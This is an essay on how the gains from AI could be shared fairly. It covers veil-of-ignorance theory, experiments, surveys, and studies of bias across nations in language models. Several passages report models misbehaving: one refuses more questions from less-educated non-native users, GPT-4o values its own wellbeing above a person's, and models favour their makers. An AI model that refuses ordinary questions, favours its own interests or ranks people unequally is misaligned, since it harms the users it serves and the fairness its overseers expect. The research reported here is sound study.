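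Harsanyi considered maximin irrational. Suppose you can have a dull, badly paid job in New York or an excellent one in Chicago, but you must fly to Chicago to take it. The worst outcome of taking the Chicago job is death in a plane crash, so under maximin you should stay in New York however safe the plane is. He also argued that no one can avoid using probabilities. If you can choose between getting $100 if a candidate wins an election and getting $100 if she loses, your choice shows which result you think is at least as likely. A person who always prepares for the worst is acting as if it were nearly certain.

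His objection also applies to sharing AI's benefits. Suppose developers could give each person in B $33,000 and each person in A $500,000, instead of giving each person in B $33,333. Maximin rules out this plan because each person in B would get $333 less. Under Harsanyi's rule with log utility, the plan is better by a wide margin. Rawls's usual reply was that such cases do not arise in practice, because the worst-off tend to gain when the better-off do. Arrow thought this was clearly false, since a government can cut welfare payments and the top rate of income tax at the same time. He added that if everyone's gains did rise together, maximin and the utilitarian sum would lead to the same policies.

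Arrow also showed that maximin is an extreme case of Harsanyi's rule. Suppose utility is −1/*y*ᵃ, where *y* is income and a larger *a* means more aversion to risk. As *a* grows, average utility depends more and more on the lowest income, and in the limit it depends on nothing else. In the example, the plan that makes A rich wins when *a* is 6 but loses when *a* is 7. A person with an *a* of 7 would be as happy with a certain $55,100 as with an even chance of $50,000 or $100,000. Such a person is very cautious, but far less so than someone who refuses to board a plane.

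Rawls's conditions for using maximin may not all hold here. Every division in the table leaves people in B with at least $12,692. If they can live decently on that, no option is unacceptable, and the third condition fails. Rawls later agreed that maximin reasoning alone cannot show that his principle is better than maximizing average utility while guaranteeing everyone a decent minimum. He relied instead on reciprocity, the idea that the better-off should not gain at the expense of the worst-off. He also worried that people who had only the guaranteed minimum would feel left behind by their society.

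Other rules for choosing without probabilities give different results again. *The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate* (2021) lists four, including minimax regret, which minimizes the most you could fall short of the best result available to you. Among the first four divisions in the table, dividing by present income has the smallest maximum regret in dollars ($25,641), but equal shares per head have the smallest in log utility. So the veil alone does not determine a rule. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed about moral ideals, not a technical point of decision theory. That seems right, because a person who objects to gains for A at B's expense will probably still object after learning the odds of living in each.

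### When sharing shrinks the gain

So far the gain has been a fixed million dollars. But if people in A built the AI and expect to lose most of what they earn from it, they may build less. Arrow describes the same problem with income tax. As the tax rate on the most productive people rises, they work less, and beyond some point the tax raises less money for the poor than a lower rate would. He thought only this effect kept maximin from requiring a 100% tax above a certain income.

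Equal shares leave B better off than a division by present income unless the incentive effect is very large. Dividing a million dollars by present income gives each person in B $7,692. Equal shares per head give them at least that much as long as the total gain is at least $307,692, so sharing equally would have to shrink the gain by more than about 69% to leave B worse off. A utilitarian with log utility would switch to dividing by present income at a loss of about 55%, because the losses in A count too. The case for giving everything to B instead of sharing equally is weaker, because doing so stops being better for B once it shrinks the gain by more than 25%.

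These thresholds apply to a single year. If equal sharing slowed the growth of the gain from 5% a year to 3%, people in B would at first receive more than under the division by present income, but after about 61 years they would receive less. Whether that matters depends partly on how much weight to give people not yet born.

Incentives also make the three formulas produce different amounts. Suppose that each percentage point of the gain that goes to B shrinks the gain by 1% of its original size, so that nothing is left if B gets everything. Maximin gives B half, which reduces the gain to $500,000 and leaves people in B with $8,333 each and people in A with $25,000 each. Total log utility is highest when B gets about 41%, which leaves people in B with about $8,060 each and people in A with about $34,800. Compared with maximin, each person in B loses about $270 and each person in A gains nearly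 $10,000. A prioritarian who uses −1/*y* in place of log utility would give B about 48%.

Nobody knows how much sharing would shrink the gains from AI. Arrow wrote in 1973 that economists knew too little about the size of incentive effects, especially for the highest earners, to draw practical conclusions from this kind of calculation. He also described a solution that works only in theory, which is to tax people on what they are able to earn instead of what they do earn, so that nobody could pay less by working less. But people would then have a strong reason to hide their abilities, and an AI company would have a similar reason to understate what its next system could do.

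### What the example leaves out

Income is a poor guide to what people need. Arrow's example is a haemophiliac whose treatment cost about $4,000 a year at the time. If someone in A earns $50,000 but needs treatment that costs $48,000, she has only $2,000 left for everything else, less than anyone in B. Under maximin, she should then benefit first, though she received nothing in the calculation above. Rawls did not intend his principle to deal with severe disability, which he left to separate principles of health care and assistance.

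The example also leaves out who made the million dollars. Arrow recalls that his economics students found it hard to doubt that people are entitled to what they create. If that is right and only people in A created the AI, they can keep $100,000 each. Rawls and Arrow both rejected this principle and regarded people's talents as a common asset whose benefits everyone should share.

Many of the benefits of AI will not be money. An economist might compare a new medicine for A with a tutoring system for B by what people are willing to pay for each, but someone with $50,000 can pay far more for the same cure than someone with $5,000. Pricing benefits this way would give a year of good health more weight in A than in B, much as Negishi weights do.

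The most important omission may be power. Rawls's principle applies to positions of authority as well as income, but none of the divisions in the table specifies who controls the AI system or who will divide next year's gain. If people in A control both, they can stop paying B whenever they like. Someone in B who gets $25,000 a year this way is worse off than if she got the same amount from a system she partly owned, because she cannot safely plan around the money and may be afraid to oppose A on anything else.

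## What people choose in experiments and surveys

Rawls and Harsanyi each predicted what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, but neither tested his prediction. Since the 1980s, researchers have given people versions of this choice by having them pick a rule for dividing something before they learn which share is theirs. Other researchers have measured how people treat foreigners when they know their own position, and whether they support policies that would send money abroad.

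### Choosing a rule before knowing your income

*Choosing Justice* (Frohlich and Oppenheimer, 1992) reports 98 experiments with university students in Manitoba, Maryland, Florida and Warsaw. Students in groups of five read about four rules for distributing income. One maximized the lowest income (maximin), and another maximized the average. The other two also maximized the average, but one guaranteed a minimum income and the other limited the gap between the highest and lowest incomes. Most groups had to agree unanimously on a rule, after discussions that averaged about 25 minutes. In the basic version, the experimenters then randomly assigned each student an income from a distribution that fitted the group's rule, and paid the student accordingly.

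Of the 81 groups that chose a rule, 63 chose the highest average income with a guaranteed minimum. Ten chose the highest average alone, seven limited the gap between the richest and poorest, and one chose maximin, which makes the poorest as well off as possible. Many students worried that setting the minimum as high as possible would give people too little reason to work. But they also wanted to protect the poorest, and one hoped to be rich without "the feeling that there are people hungry".

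This result counts against Rawls more than against Harsanyi. Harsanyi's rule maximizes average utility, not average income, so it can also favour a lower average income with a higher minimum. The students may have chosen roughly what he would have recommended. Rawls could answer that he was writing about permanent choices whose worst outcomes are intolerable, whereas the students risked only a smaller payment. Frohlich and Oppenheimer raised the stakes in some experiments but acknowledge that the payments were still far smaller than lifetime incomes.

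Groups that agreed on a floor set it at different levels. The average floor was between $10,000 and $11,500 a year at each North American site, close to the poverty line in the experiment, but nearly $20,000 in Warsaw. In the example of countries A and B, a floor of $10,000 would give B 15% of the million-dollar gain, and a floor of $20,000 would give it 45%. The students' rule would not determine who gets the rest, because every division of a fixed gain produces the same average income.

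Some groups also earned their money over three rounds by correcting spelling mistakes in passages by the sociologist Talcott Parsons, and taxes on the best earners paid for the income floor. Among students who received transfers, average output rose from 3.7 corrections to 5.4 if their group had chosen the rule, but stayed at about 3 if the experimenters had imposed it. Taxpayers' output rose slightly in both cases, but neither increase was statistically significant.

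This slightly eases the worry that sharing a gain will shrink it. But the experiment compared chosen rules with imposed ones, not taxed work with untaxed work, so it doesn't show how much more the students would have done without the tax. Only 59 of them received transfers. The students' behaviour is also weak evidence of how an investor would decide whether to pay for a data centre.

Americans in a different experiment seemed more sympathetic to maximin. In *Distributional preferences in larger groups*, Fisman, Kuziemko and Vannutelli (2020) asked people online to choose between pairs of hypothetical income distributions for seven or more people. Participants tended to choose the distribution that gave the poorest person more, but cared little about other low incomes. The two results may differ because Fisman and colleagues' participants chose between fixed incomes, so they had no reason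 to think about incentives to work.

### Choosing a principle for an AI assistant

*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) applied the veil to AI. The team was mostly at DeepMind and included Iason Gabriel, who had proposed the idea in his 2020 paper. The five online studies had 2,508 participants, about 2,000 of them in the first three, which included only UK residents. Each participant had a field of trees to harvest, alongside three other players and an AI assistant. Some fields had many more trees than others. Participants chose whether the assistant should help the most disadvantaged players or maximize the total harvest by helping the players with the best fields. Only some participants knew which field was theirs when they chose.

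In the second study, which had 890 participants, the odds of choosing to help the worst-off were 2.6 times as high behind the veil. For example, if half of the people who knew their field had made that choice, about 72% would have made it behind the veil. The effect also appeared in three of the other studies. In the fifth, the researchers replaced the descriptions of the two principles with "Principle A" and "Principle B", though a chart still showed participants who would get what. The veil then no longer had a clear effect, so people may have been responding partly to the word "disadvantaged".

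After the harvest, the researchers gave each person a new field and asked which principle they would choose for another round. Some people who had chosen to help the worst-off now had a good field and stood to lose from that principle. In the second study, 66% of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept the principle, compared with 30% of those who had known their field. Only 29% of the people who had chosen the largest harvest behind the veil kept that principle when it would hurt them. However, the extra round was hypothetical, so people gave up nothing by keeping their principle.

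Weidinger and colleagues think the veil works mainly by making people consider fairness, not by making them cautious. In the first study, mentioning fairness when explaining a choice accounted for 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while attitude to risk accounted for 6.5%. But participants gave their reasons after choosing, and people who have just helped the disadvantaged can easily describe that choice as fair. In the fourth study, participants behind the veil were still more likely to help the worst-off even though they knew the other players were bots, so concern for other people can't fully explain the effect.

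Weidinger and colleagues' participants could choose between only two principles. Many might have rejected both if they had been offered a high average with a floor, as most of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups did when they had that option. Weidinger and colleagues suggest testing such mixed principles, along with cases in which one player owns the AI. Ownership could matter a great deal, because a developer that has paid for a system may feel entitled to its output in a way that a player with a randomly assigned field does not. The assistant was only a simple helper in a game, so the experiment provides little evidence about who should control a system that could transform the economy.

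### Letting an AI design the rule

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues had an AI system look for a sharing rule that people would vote for. In their game, one of four players gets 10 coins each round and the other three each get the same smaller number. In the equal version, all four get 10. Each player decides how many coins to put into a common fund, which grows by 60% before a rule divides it among the players.

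The researchers began with three standard rules. A strict egalitarian rule gives everyone the same amount. A libertarian rule gives each player 1.6 times what she put in. A liberal egalitarian rule pays each player in proportion to the fraction of her coins that she put in, so a poor player who gives everything gets more than a rich player who gives half. Suppose the rich player puts in 5 of her 10 coins and each of the three poor players puts in both of her coins. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6, and the rules divide it as follows.

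| Rule | Coins to the rich player | Coins to each poor player |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 2.5 | 5.0 |

To find a more popular rule, Koster and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate how earlier human players had contributed and voted. A second AI system then adjusted its rule by trial and error to win as many votes as possible from these simulated players. New human players then tried that rule and one of the standard rules for ten rounds each and voted on which to play again.

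The AI's rule won 66% of the votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 61% against the libertarian one and 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian one. It had no reliable lead over the liberal egalitarian rule when endowments were most unequal. These two rules are similar, but the AI's rule pays almost nothing to players who put in less than about half their coins. It also won 62% of the votes against human referees, who had trained for about an hour and earned £2 for each vote.

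These players knew whether they were rich or poor, and they voted accordingly. When the AI's rule competed with the libertarian rule in unequal games, about 77% of the poor players voted for the AI's rule, but only 22% of the rich players did. The AI's rule won because there were three poor players for every rich one. Koster and colleagues accept that their method could favour a majority over a minority in other settings, and they suggest building in protections for minorities, as many legal systems do.

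Taking too much from the rich player also backfired. The researchers trained another rule on simulated players who cared only about their own winnings. In unequal games, this rule paid out mainly to the poor players. Rich players soon stopped contributing, which left less for everyone. In a vote between the two rules, 57% preferred the original. A developer that can withhold its technology is in a similar position to the rich player, so there is a limit to how much a sharing scheme can take if it depends on the developer's cooperation.

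Saetra and colleagues (2022), in *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, object to the name "Democratic AI" and call the work essentially experimental economics coupled with machine learning. This seems right. The players, from the UK and the United States, compared two rules in a game that took half an hour and paid at most £8. They could not propose a third rule or discuss which was fair. Koster and colleagues present the method as a research tool and say that elected people should still decide policy.

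### Giving to compatriots and foreigners

Participants in all of these experiments knew their own nationality. The students in Warsaw, for example, knew that they were Polish and that they were dividing money with other students in Warsaw. To find out which rule people would impartially choose for sharing AI's benefits across the world, researchers would have to hide from participants whether they lived in a rich or a poor country.

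*National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world* (Romano, Sutter and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which 18,411 people in 42 countries played a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by keeping money but both do better if both give than if both keep it. Both players started with 10 units, each worth two and a half minutes' average pay in the player's country, and could give any number to the other, who received double. If both gave everything, each ended up with 20 units, but a player who kept everything while the other gave everything ended up with 30. Each person made 12 such decisions, four with compatriots, four with foreigners and four with people whose nationality they didn't know.

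People gave away about 41% of their units on average, and in all 42 countries they gave more to compatriots. The difference was statistically significant in 39 countries but small, at about a fifth of a standard deviation overall. It ranged from 0.05 standard deviations in Peru to 0.44 in Venezuela, with 0.17 in the UK, 0.20 in India, 0.23 in the United States and 0.38 in China. Individuals within a country differed far more than countries did, and a country's institutions and religion did not predict how strongly its people favoured compatriots.

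Most participants played for hypothetical money, but Romano and colleagues paid some participants in Brazil, India and Poland real money and found no difference in how much they favoured compatriots. Participants also favoured compatriots as much when their choices were private as when they expected the researchers to publish those choices under a pseudonym, so they were probably not just trying to look loyal.

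Trust may explain part of the favouritism. Players expected compatriots to give more, and those who expected this tended to favour them. This motive might matter less in sharing the gains from AI, because the giver doesn't need to guess what the recipient will do in return. But favouritism could be stronger when the stakes are high, since giving up a large part of one's income is much harder than giving away a few units in a game. The favouritism also seems to reflect extra generosity towards compatriots, not hostility towards foreigners. That fits a special duty to compatriots better than the idea that foreigners are owed nothing.

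### Support for worldwide payments

Surveys can cover much larger sums than experiments, but respondents don't have to pay anything. *Majority support for global redistributive and climate policies* (Fabre, Douenne and Mattauch, 2025) reports that, among 40,680 people surveyed in 20 countries, large majorities supported a worldwide price on carbon emissions that would fund equal cash payments. This is close to applying the rule of equal shares per head to the whole world.

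People often approve of a policy until they hear what it costs, so Fabre, Douenne and Mattauch put the plan to another 8,000 people in the United States, France, Germany, Spain and the UK between January and April 2023 (*International Attitudes Toward Global Policies*, 2023). The earlier 20-country data came from another team's survey in 2021 and 2022. In the new surveys, three quarters of Europeans and half of Americans supported the plan even when they understood that it would cost them money. People also preferred political programmes that included it to programmes that did not, which suggests that they were not just giving the answer they thought sounded generous.

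Respondents also supported more foreign aid and a wealth tax to fund low-income countries, but the wording of the questions may have increased support. CNRS News quotes one question about taxing some of the world's richest people "to support low-income countries that meet international standards for climate action". It also mentions health care, education and clean drinking water, which few people oppose. Some respondents might have answered differently if it had mentioned corrupt governments. Another question proposed a world assembly to draft climate treaties, "with every adult in the world having one vote". The published percentages leave out people with no opinion, which can make support look stronger. If 40% supported a policy, 30% opposed it and 30% had no opinion, the chart would show 57% support.

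Support for sharing carbon revenue may not carry over to AI. A carbon price makes people pay for harm they cause, and it slows climate change, which threatens them too. A tax on AI profits has neither advantage, and the people who pay it may feel they earned the money. But it would fall on a few companies and their shareholders rather than on everyone who buys petrol, which could make it more popular.

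People may also care about the form the benefit takes. *Americans favor predistributive over redistributive economic policies* uses national US surveys to compare policies that change what people earn, such as minimum wages, with taxes and transfers that move money afterwards. Support for the first kind was 14 points higher on a 100-point scale. Americans might therefore prefer a plan that gives workers or citizens shares in AI companies to one that taxes the companies and sends out cheques, even if both pay the same amount.

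A poll about sharing AI's gains has to specify who would pay and which public would receive the money. In the example of countries A and B, suppose A built the AI and could keep the whole million dollars. Nearly everyone in A might agree that AI should benefit all of humanity, because agreeing costs them nothing. A national dividend would give each person in A $100,000 and people in B nothing, while equal shares would give everyone in both countries $25,000. Someone in A who says that "the public" should share in AI's profits could mean the people of A or the people of both countries. Unless the poll mentions that she would get $75,000 less under equal shares, her answer doesn't show whether she would give up that money.

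### Popularity, the veil and justice

People can favour their compatriots and still support sharing with everyone. A voter in Madrid who gives slightly more to Spaniards in a game can, without contradiction, support equal carbon payments to every person on Earth. In these studies, self-interest seems to be a bigger obstacle to sharing than national feeling. In Koster and colleagues' game, which didn't involve nationality, self-interest divided rich and poor players even though luck had decided who was rich.

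A majority vote doesn't make a division just, because the result depends on who votes. If all 40 people in A and B voted for whatever paid them most, 75% would vote to give the whole million dollars to B. If only the people in A voted, they would all vote to keep it.

The veil removes this kind of bias, but its results depend on which options the researchers offer and how they describe them. It also assumes that nobody has a prior claim to the money, which Nozick would reject. Oklahoma State University's *Unit 5* accepts that the veil on its own leads people to ignore too much of the real world, but still defends the exercise as a way to notice how personal concerns bias people's ideas of justice.

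Frohlich and Oppenheimer think experiments can help discover what is fair. They argue that a choice has moral weight only to the extent that the experiment's conditions made people reason impartially. To check this, they compared Polish and North American students, who had different values and aspirations but chose similar rules. This is some evidence that the students' backgrounds did not determine their choices. But impartial people could still be wrong, for example if they know less about poverty than poor people do and unanimously agree on a minimum income that is too low. Weidinger and colleagues make the weaker claim that experiments can inform a moral debate but not settle it.

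The experiments are better evidence about which rules might last. Many people kept to a rule for helping the worst-off after they learned that it would hurt them, especially if they had chosen it behind the veil. Low earners also worked more when their group had chosen a rule than when experimenters had imposed the same rule. If something similar happens outside the laboratory, giving people in poor countries a say in how a fund works could make it more stable, even if their payments stayed the same. But these experiments lasted minutes or hours, while a fund for AI profits would have to survive for decades.

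We learn more from surveys about what voters would tolerate, but tolerance alone has not produced policy. *Public international redistribution in high income countries* (2025), a later paper by Fabre, notes that politicians and the public rarely discuss international redistribution despite strong stated support for it. According to the World Inequality Lab (2025), the paper draws on a survey in eleven countries, including Japan, Russia, Saudi Arabia and the United States. In PIK's *Encouraging findings on public acceptance of global climate policy*, Fabre says it is not yet clear how far misperceptions and interest groups explain the lack of progress. Interest groups could be a larger obstacle to sharing the benefits of AI, because a few companies would lose a great deal while most voters would gain or lose much less.

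## Tests of whether AI systems treat people of different countries and cultures alike

People may agree on an impartial rule and then leave software to apply it. For example, a development bank could use a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to rank clinics that apply for money. If the model favours some nationalities, gives worse answers in some languages or assumes one culture's values, some people will get less than they should under the rule. If a $1 billion fund for all humanity relied on a model that shifted 5% of the money towards applicants from certain countries, $50 million would move without anyone choosing to move it, and the shift could be hard to notice.

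### How choices imply a value for a life

Asking a model directly whether it values all nationalities equally reveals little, because it will probably say yes. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) inferred the answer from many choices between two outcomes, such as different numbers of people from two countries being saved from terminal illness. They asked the model which state of the world it would prefer and allowed it to answer only "A" or "B". They repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options, since some models always pick the same letter when they have no preference.

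Next, they gave each outcome a utility score that varies randomly around an average μ with variance σ². The probability that the model picks outcome *x* over outcome *y* is then

*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ turns the gap between the scores into a probability. If the averages are equal, the probability is 50%. If μₓ is higher by 1 and each variance is 0.5, it is about 84%. A computer finds the scores that best fit all the choices.

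In the last step, Mazeika and colleagues compared countries. They fitted a curve *U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b* for each country, where *N* is the number of people saved, and left out cases where the curve fitted badly. They could then calculate how many people from a second country have the same score as one person from the first. If the two countries have the same slope *a*, the answer is *e* raised to the power (*b*₁ − *b*₂)/*a*.

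GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, gave about ten American lives the same score as one Japanese life. It scored Pakistani lives above Chinese lives, and Chinese lives above American lives. *Frontier LLM Race Sex Exchange Rates*, a forum post about later tests, gives the original ratio between Nigerians and Americans as roughly 20 to 1. GPT-4o also treated one atheist's life as equal to about ten Christians' lives.

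### Why the ratios are unreliable

A large ratio can mean either that nationality has a strong effect on the model's choices or that the number of people saved has a weak one. If *b* is 0.5 higher for Japan than for the United States, one Japanese life equals 1.6 American lives when *a* is 1, but 12 when *a* is 0.2. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) deals with a similar problem by reporting medians for exchange rates between money and other goods, since these rates have no upper limit as the weight on money approaches zero.

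The question is also ambiguous because Mazeika and colleagues asked which states of the world the model preferred, not whom it would rescue. News that a Nigerian has recovered from malaria is good. The same news about someone in Ohio would also be evidence that malaria has reached Ohio, so a person who valued both lives equally might still prefer the first. This probably explains less of the actual result, since people everywhere get terminal illnesses, but a model's choices may still reflect what an outcome implies about the rest of the world.

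Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's scores stayed similar when they made superficial changes to the questions: translating them into six other languages, adding typing errors, rephrasing them or putting them after pages of computer code. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues made a more substantial change in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026). They told five models that they were writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and had them make similar choices as part of that task.

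The broad order of outcomes hardly changed across contexts, but the exchange rates did. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate was 2.47 times the lowest, and for one pair in ten it was at least about 22 times the lowest. The amount of money equivalent to a human life varied by a median factor of 1.89. A ratio of ten to one measured for a model in one context could therefore be much larger or smaller in another.

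Every such ratio also assumes that one set of scores can describe all of a model's choices. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested this assumption with questions about shopping. If a model says that a customer would pay $50 for one item and $30 for another, it should also say that $20 would make the customer indifferent to swapping them. They conclude that no single utility function faithfully summarizes the models' answers. They studied models' guesses about customers, so their result is only indirect evidence about how models value lives.

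### Newer models

Some models released after GPT-4o also ranked people unequally. *Frontier LLM Race Sex Exchange Rates*, by a blogger who writes as Arctotherium, tested how models from 2025 valued people, mainly by race, sex and immigration status. Claude Sonnet 4.5 valued one Black life as much as eight white lives. GPT-5 treated most racial groups alike but valued white people one-twentieth as much as the others. It also valued most immigrants two to three times as much as native-born Americans. The Chinese model DeepSeek V3.1 instead valued native-born Americans 4.3 times as much as skilled immigrants. Grok 4 Fast valued people roughly equally across race and sex, so large ratios are not inevitable. These are one blogger's results, and all the doubts about the method apply to them.

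In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the procedure on seven models, most of them released in 2026. The table lists the countries in each model's three highest-ranked and three lowest-ranked outcomes. The highest-ranked outcomes all save 60 people and the lowest-ranked all save one person, so the table does not give exchange rates.

| Model | Highest (60 people saved) | Lowest (1 person saved) |
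|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Kenya, Ethiopia, DR Congo | Russia, Saudi Arabia, Turkmenistan |
| Kimi K2.5 | Eswatini, DR Congo, Tanzania | North Korea, Saudi Arabia, Russia |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Indonesia, Bangladesh, Vietnam | Saudi Arabia, Russia, Turkmenistan |
| GLM-5.1 | Nigeria, Sudan, Ethiopia | Norway, Saudi Arabia, Germany |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | DR Congo, Sudan, Yemen | Russia, Germany, United States |
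| Qwen3.5 9B | Bangladesh, Yemen, Sudan | Saudi Arabia, Russia, Maldives |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | DR Congo, Ethiopia, Yemen | Finland, Norway, United Kingdom |

Someone who gives priority to the worse off might defend part of this pattern, because people in Yemen or Sudan are on average much worse off than people in Norway. That defense doesn't cover the model that ranked North Koreans last, since they are also very poor. Saudi Arabia and Russia are each near the bottom for five of the seven models. The rankings may partly reflect the reputations of governments, which is a bad reason to care less about the people who live under them.

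Models can rank countries quite differently on questions about admiration than on questions about rescue. Trhlik and colleagues describe an earlier audit in which GPT-4o-mini compared places 20.3 million times, on questions such as which has more beautiful people, and tended to favour rich Western ones. In their own tests of 15 countries, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the French model Mistral Small 4 and the Chinese model Qwen3 leaned towards the poorer countries of the Global South on subjective questions. Compared with their averages, all five models tested leaned more towards richer countries when asked a question without a task, and more towards poorer ones when writing a video script. An auditor who only asks questions without a task would therefore overestimate how much a model favours rich countries.

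### Worse answers for some users

A model that ranks all nationalities equally can still serve some of them badly. One way to measure this is to give it the same exam in several languages. OpenAI had translators put a widely used multiple-choice exam into 14 languages. According to the company's system cards, its 2024 model o1 answered about 75% of the questions correctly in Yoruba, a major Nigerian language, and its 2025 model GPT-5 about 81%. Both models scored around 90% in Spanish.

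On these figures, the gap narrowed from roughly 15 percentage points to 10. But GPT-5 still made about twice as many mistakes in Yoruba as in Spanish, and that ratio matters more to someone who relies on its answers. Such an exam also doesn't test whether a model can interpret a farmer's spoken description of a sick goat, or has accurate information about which medicines a clinic in Ibadan stocks.

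Another method keeps the question the same and changes the person asking it. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put short descriptions of invented users before questions about science and common misconceptions. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 tended to give less accurate answers to users who had less education, knew less English or came from outside the United States. Claude 3 Opus refused almost 11% of the questions from less educated users who were not native English speakers, compared with 3.6% when there was no description. Developers have since replaced all three models, so these results show that the problem can occur, but not how large it is today.

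The two methods detect different faults. A model scores lower on the exam if it knows less Yoruba, which a developer could partly blame on a shortage of Yoruba text. That shortage can't explain a difference in answers when the user writes the same English question and only her biography changes.

### Whose values the answers resemble

The World Values Survey asks representative samples of people in dozens of countries about religion, family, work and politics. Researchers give a model the same multiple-choice questions and compare its answers with each country's. If 80% of people in one country and 30% in another say that divorce can be justified, a model that gives this answer a probability of 75% is much closer to the first country. Researchers average over many questions to get a similarity score for each country.

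*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus and colleagues, 2023), a study from Anthropic, compared a model's answers to questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center with the answers of people in different countries. By default, the model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. Telling it to answer as someone from a particular country moved its answers closer to that country's, but they sometimes repeated stereotypes. Translating the questions did not reliably make the answers more like those of people who speak the language, so a person who asks in Turkish may still get answers that reflect American opinions.

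Naming the country in the prompt seems to work better than changing the language. In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao and colleagues (2024) found that it brought answers closer to the national average for 71% to 81% of countries in GPT-4 and its immediate successors. It can make the match worse for the remaining countries, and a national average is a poor guide to what a member of a minority believes. Most users also would not think to name their country.

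Developers can also train different values into a model, but they have to decide whose values to use. Mazeika and colleagues simulated a citizens' assembly and trained a small Llama model to match its choices, which raised the model's agreement with the assembly from 73% to 91%. However, they based the simulated citizens on American census data and made each one a Democrat or a Republican. Such an assembly might make a model fairer among Americans, but it doesn't represent people in other countries.

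### Whether a model favours its maker

A model could also be partial to the company that built it. The late-2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, says a model must not pursue revenue for OpenAI as a goal in itself. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, lets Claude consider legal, financial and reputational harm that its own behaviour could cause the company, but otherwise gives Anthropic's interests no special weight when Claude informs or advises people. If Claude would help a journalist with a critical story about another company, it should help in the same way with one about Anthropic.

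The exception in Anthropic's rule could be hard to apply. If Claude truthfully tells a hospital that a rival's product is better, Anthropic loses a sale, and someone could call that financial harm caused by Claude's behaviour. Under the rule against giving Anthropic's interests special weight in advice, Claude should probably recommend the rival's product anyway. Both companies also rank their own rules above users' wishes, so a model can follow its maker's instructions without favouring its maker's products.

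*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) tested whether models favor themselves and the companies that made them. In word association tasks, chatbots linked positive words with their own names and companies more than with competitors'. They also showed bias when asked for advice on realistic decisions, including one about a candidate who had praised one model and dismissed another. In both cases, they favored whichever identity the researchers had assigned them, even if it was wrong. A model may therefore pass such a test without information about who made it, but fail in a company's product that specifies its name.

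Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Newer models don't all share this pattern. GLM-5.1 and MiMo V2.5 Pro ranked saving one artificial intelligence among their lowest outcomes, close to saving a cockroach. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rankings depended on the task. When writing a school essay, it ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death in a given region for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other contexts.

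### Whether the answers predict what models do

Zhou and Ackerman tested whether the rankings affect how well models work. They asked each model to write essays, grant summaries and reports on technical failures, and to translate Chinese texts. They told the model that if its work won a competition, a sponsor would fund an outcome such as saving people from a certain country. The outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of the model's own ranking. Other models then judged the work without knowing which outcome was at stake.

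Work for a high-ranked outcome won 51.2% of the decided comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. Telling the models to make a strong effort produced the better version 76.8% of the time, so they could do better. They also did worse when the sponsor's cause was harmful. So a model that ranks Kenyans above Russians will not necessarily write a worse essay when Russians would benefit, at least among the models tested, which did not include the most capable ones.

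This is more reassuring about models' motivation than about their advice, because ranking clinics for a development bank is much closer to the original forced choices than writing an essay is. Zhou and Ackerman note that an earlier study by Slama and colleagues found a link between models' preferences and their advice on donations. Such a link doesn't always appear, however. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* cites evidence that GPT-4o strongly associates men with male-dominated jobs but does not systematically favour them when it selects candidates.

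A bank that wants to know whether its system is impartial would learn more by testing the system itself. It could submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's country, using the same instructions and documents as in real decisions, and repeat the test whenever the developer changes the model. Even a perfect result would cover only people who apply, and would miss someone like a nurse in Ibadan who gave up because the application assistant misunderstood her Yoruba.

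## Who gains without deliberate sharing: usage data and economic models

Even an impartial AI system helps only the people who use it or who gain from someone else's use. Companies already sell AI, or give it away, in most of the world for commercial reasons. If that were enough to benefit everyone, nobody would need a special scheme to share the benefits. Usage data can partly show whether it is enough for today's AI. For transformative AI there are only economic models, whose results depend heavily on their assumptions.

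### Who uses AI now

Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 in each country who used a generative AI product, such as a chatbot or an image generator, in a given period. In the second quarter of 2026, the share was 18.8% worldwide, according to Infobae's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026). It was 28.8% in what Microsoft calls the Global North, broadly the richer economies, and 16.2% in the Global South. Heute's *Österreich bei KI-Nutzung weltweit auf Platz 18* gives 73.3% for the United Arab Emirates, 49.9% for Ireland and only 33.0% for the United States, where companies developed many of the leading models. South Africa's share was 23.1% in the first quarter of 2026, according to IT-Online's *SA holds its own as global AI adoption accelerates* (2026).

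Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) warns that the gap in AI use between North and South is widening, and in percentage points it grew from 9.8 in the first half of 2025 to 12.6 a year later. But use grew at nearly the same pace in both, since the North's rate was about 1.75 times the South's at the start of that period and 1.78 times at the end. In the latest quarter, use grew slightly faster in the South, by 5.2% against 4.7%. The South seems to be following the North from a lower starting point, without catching up.

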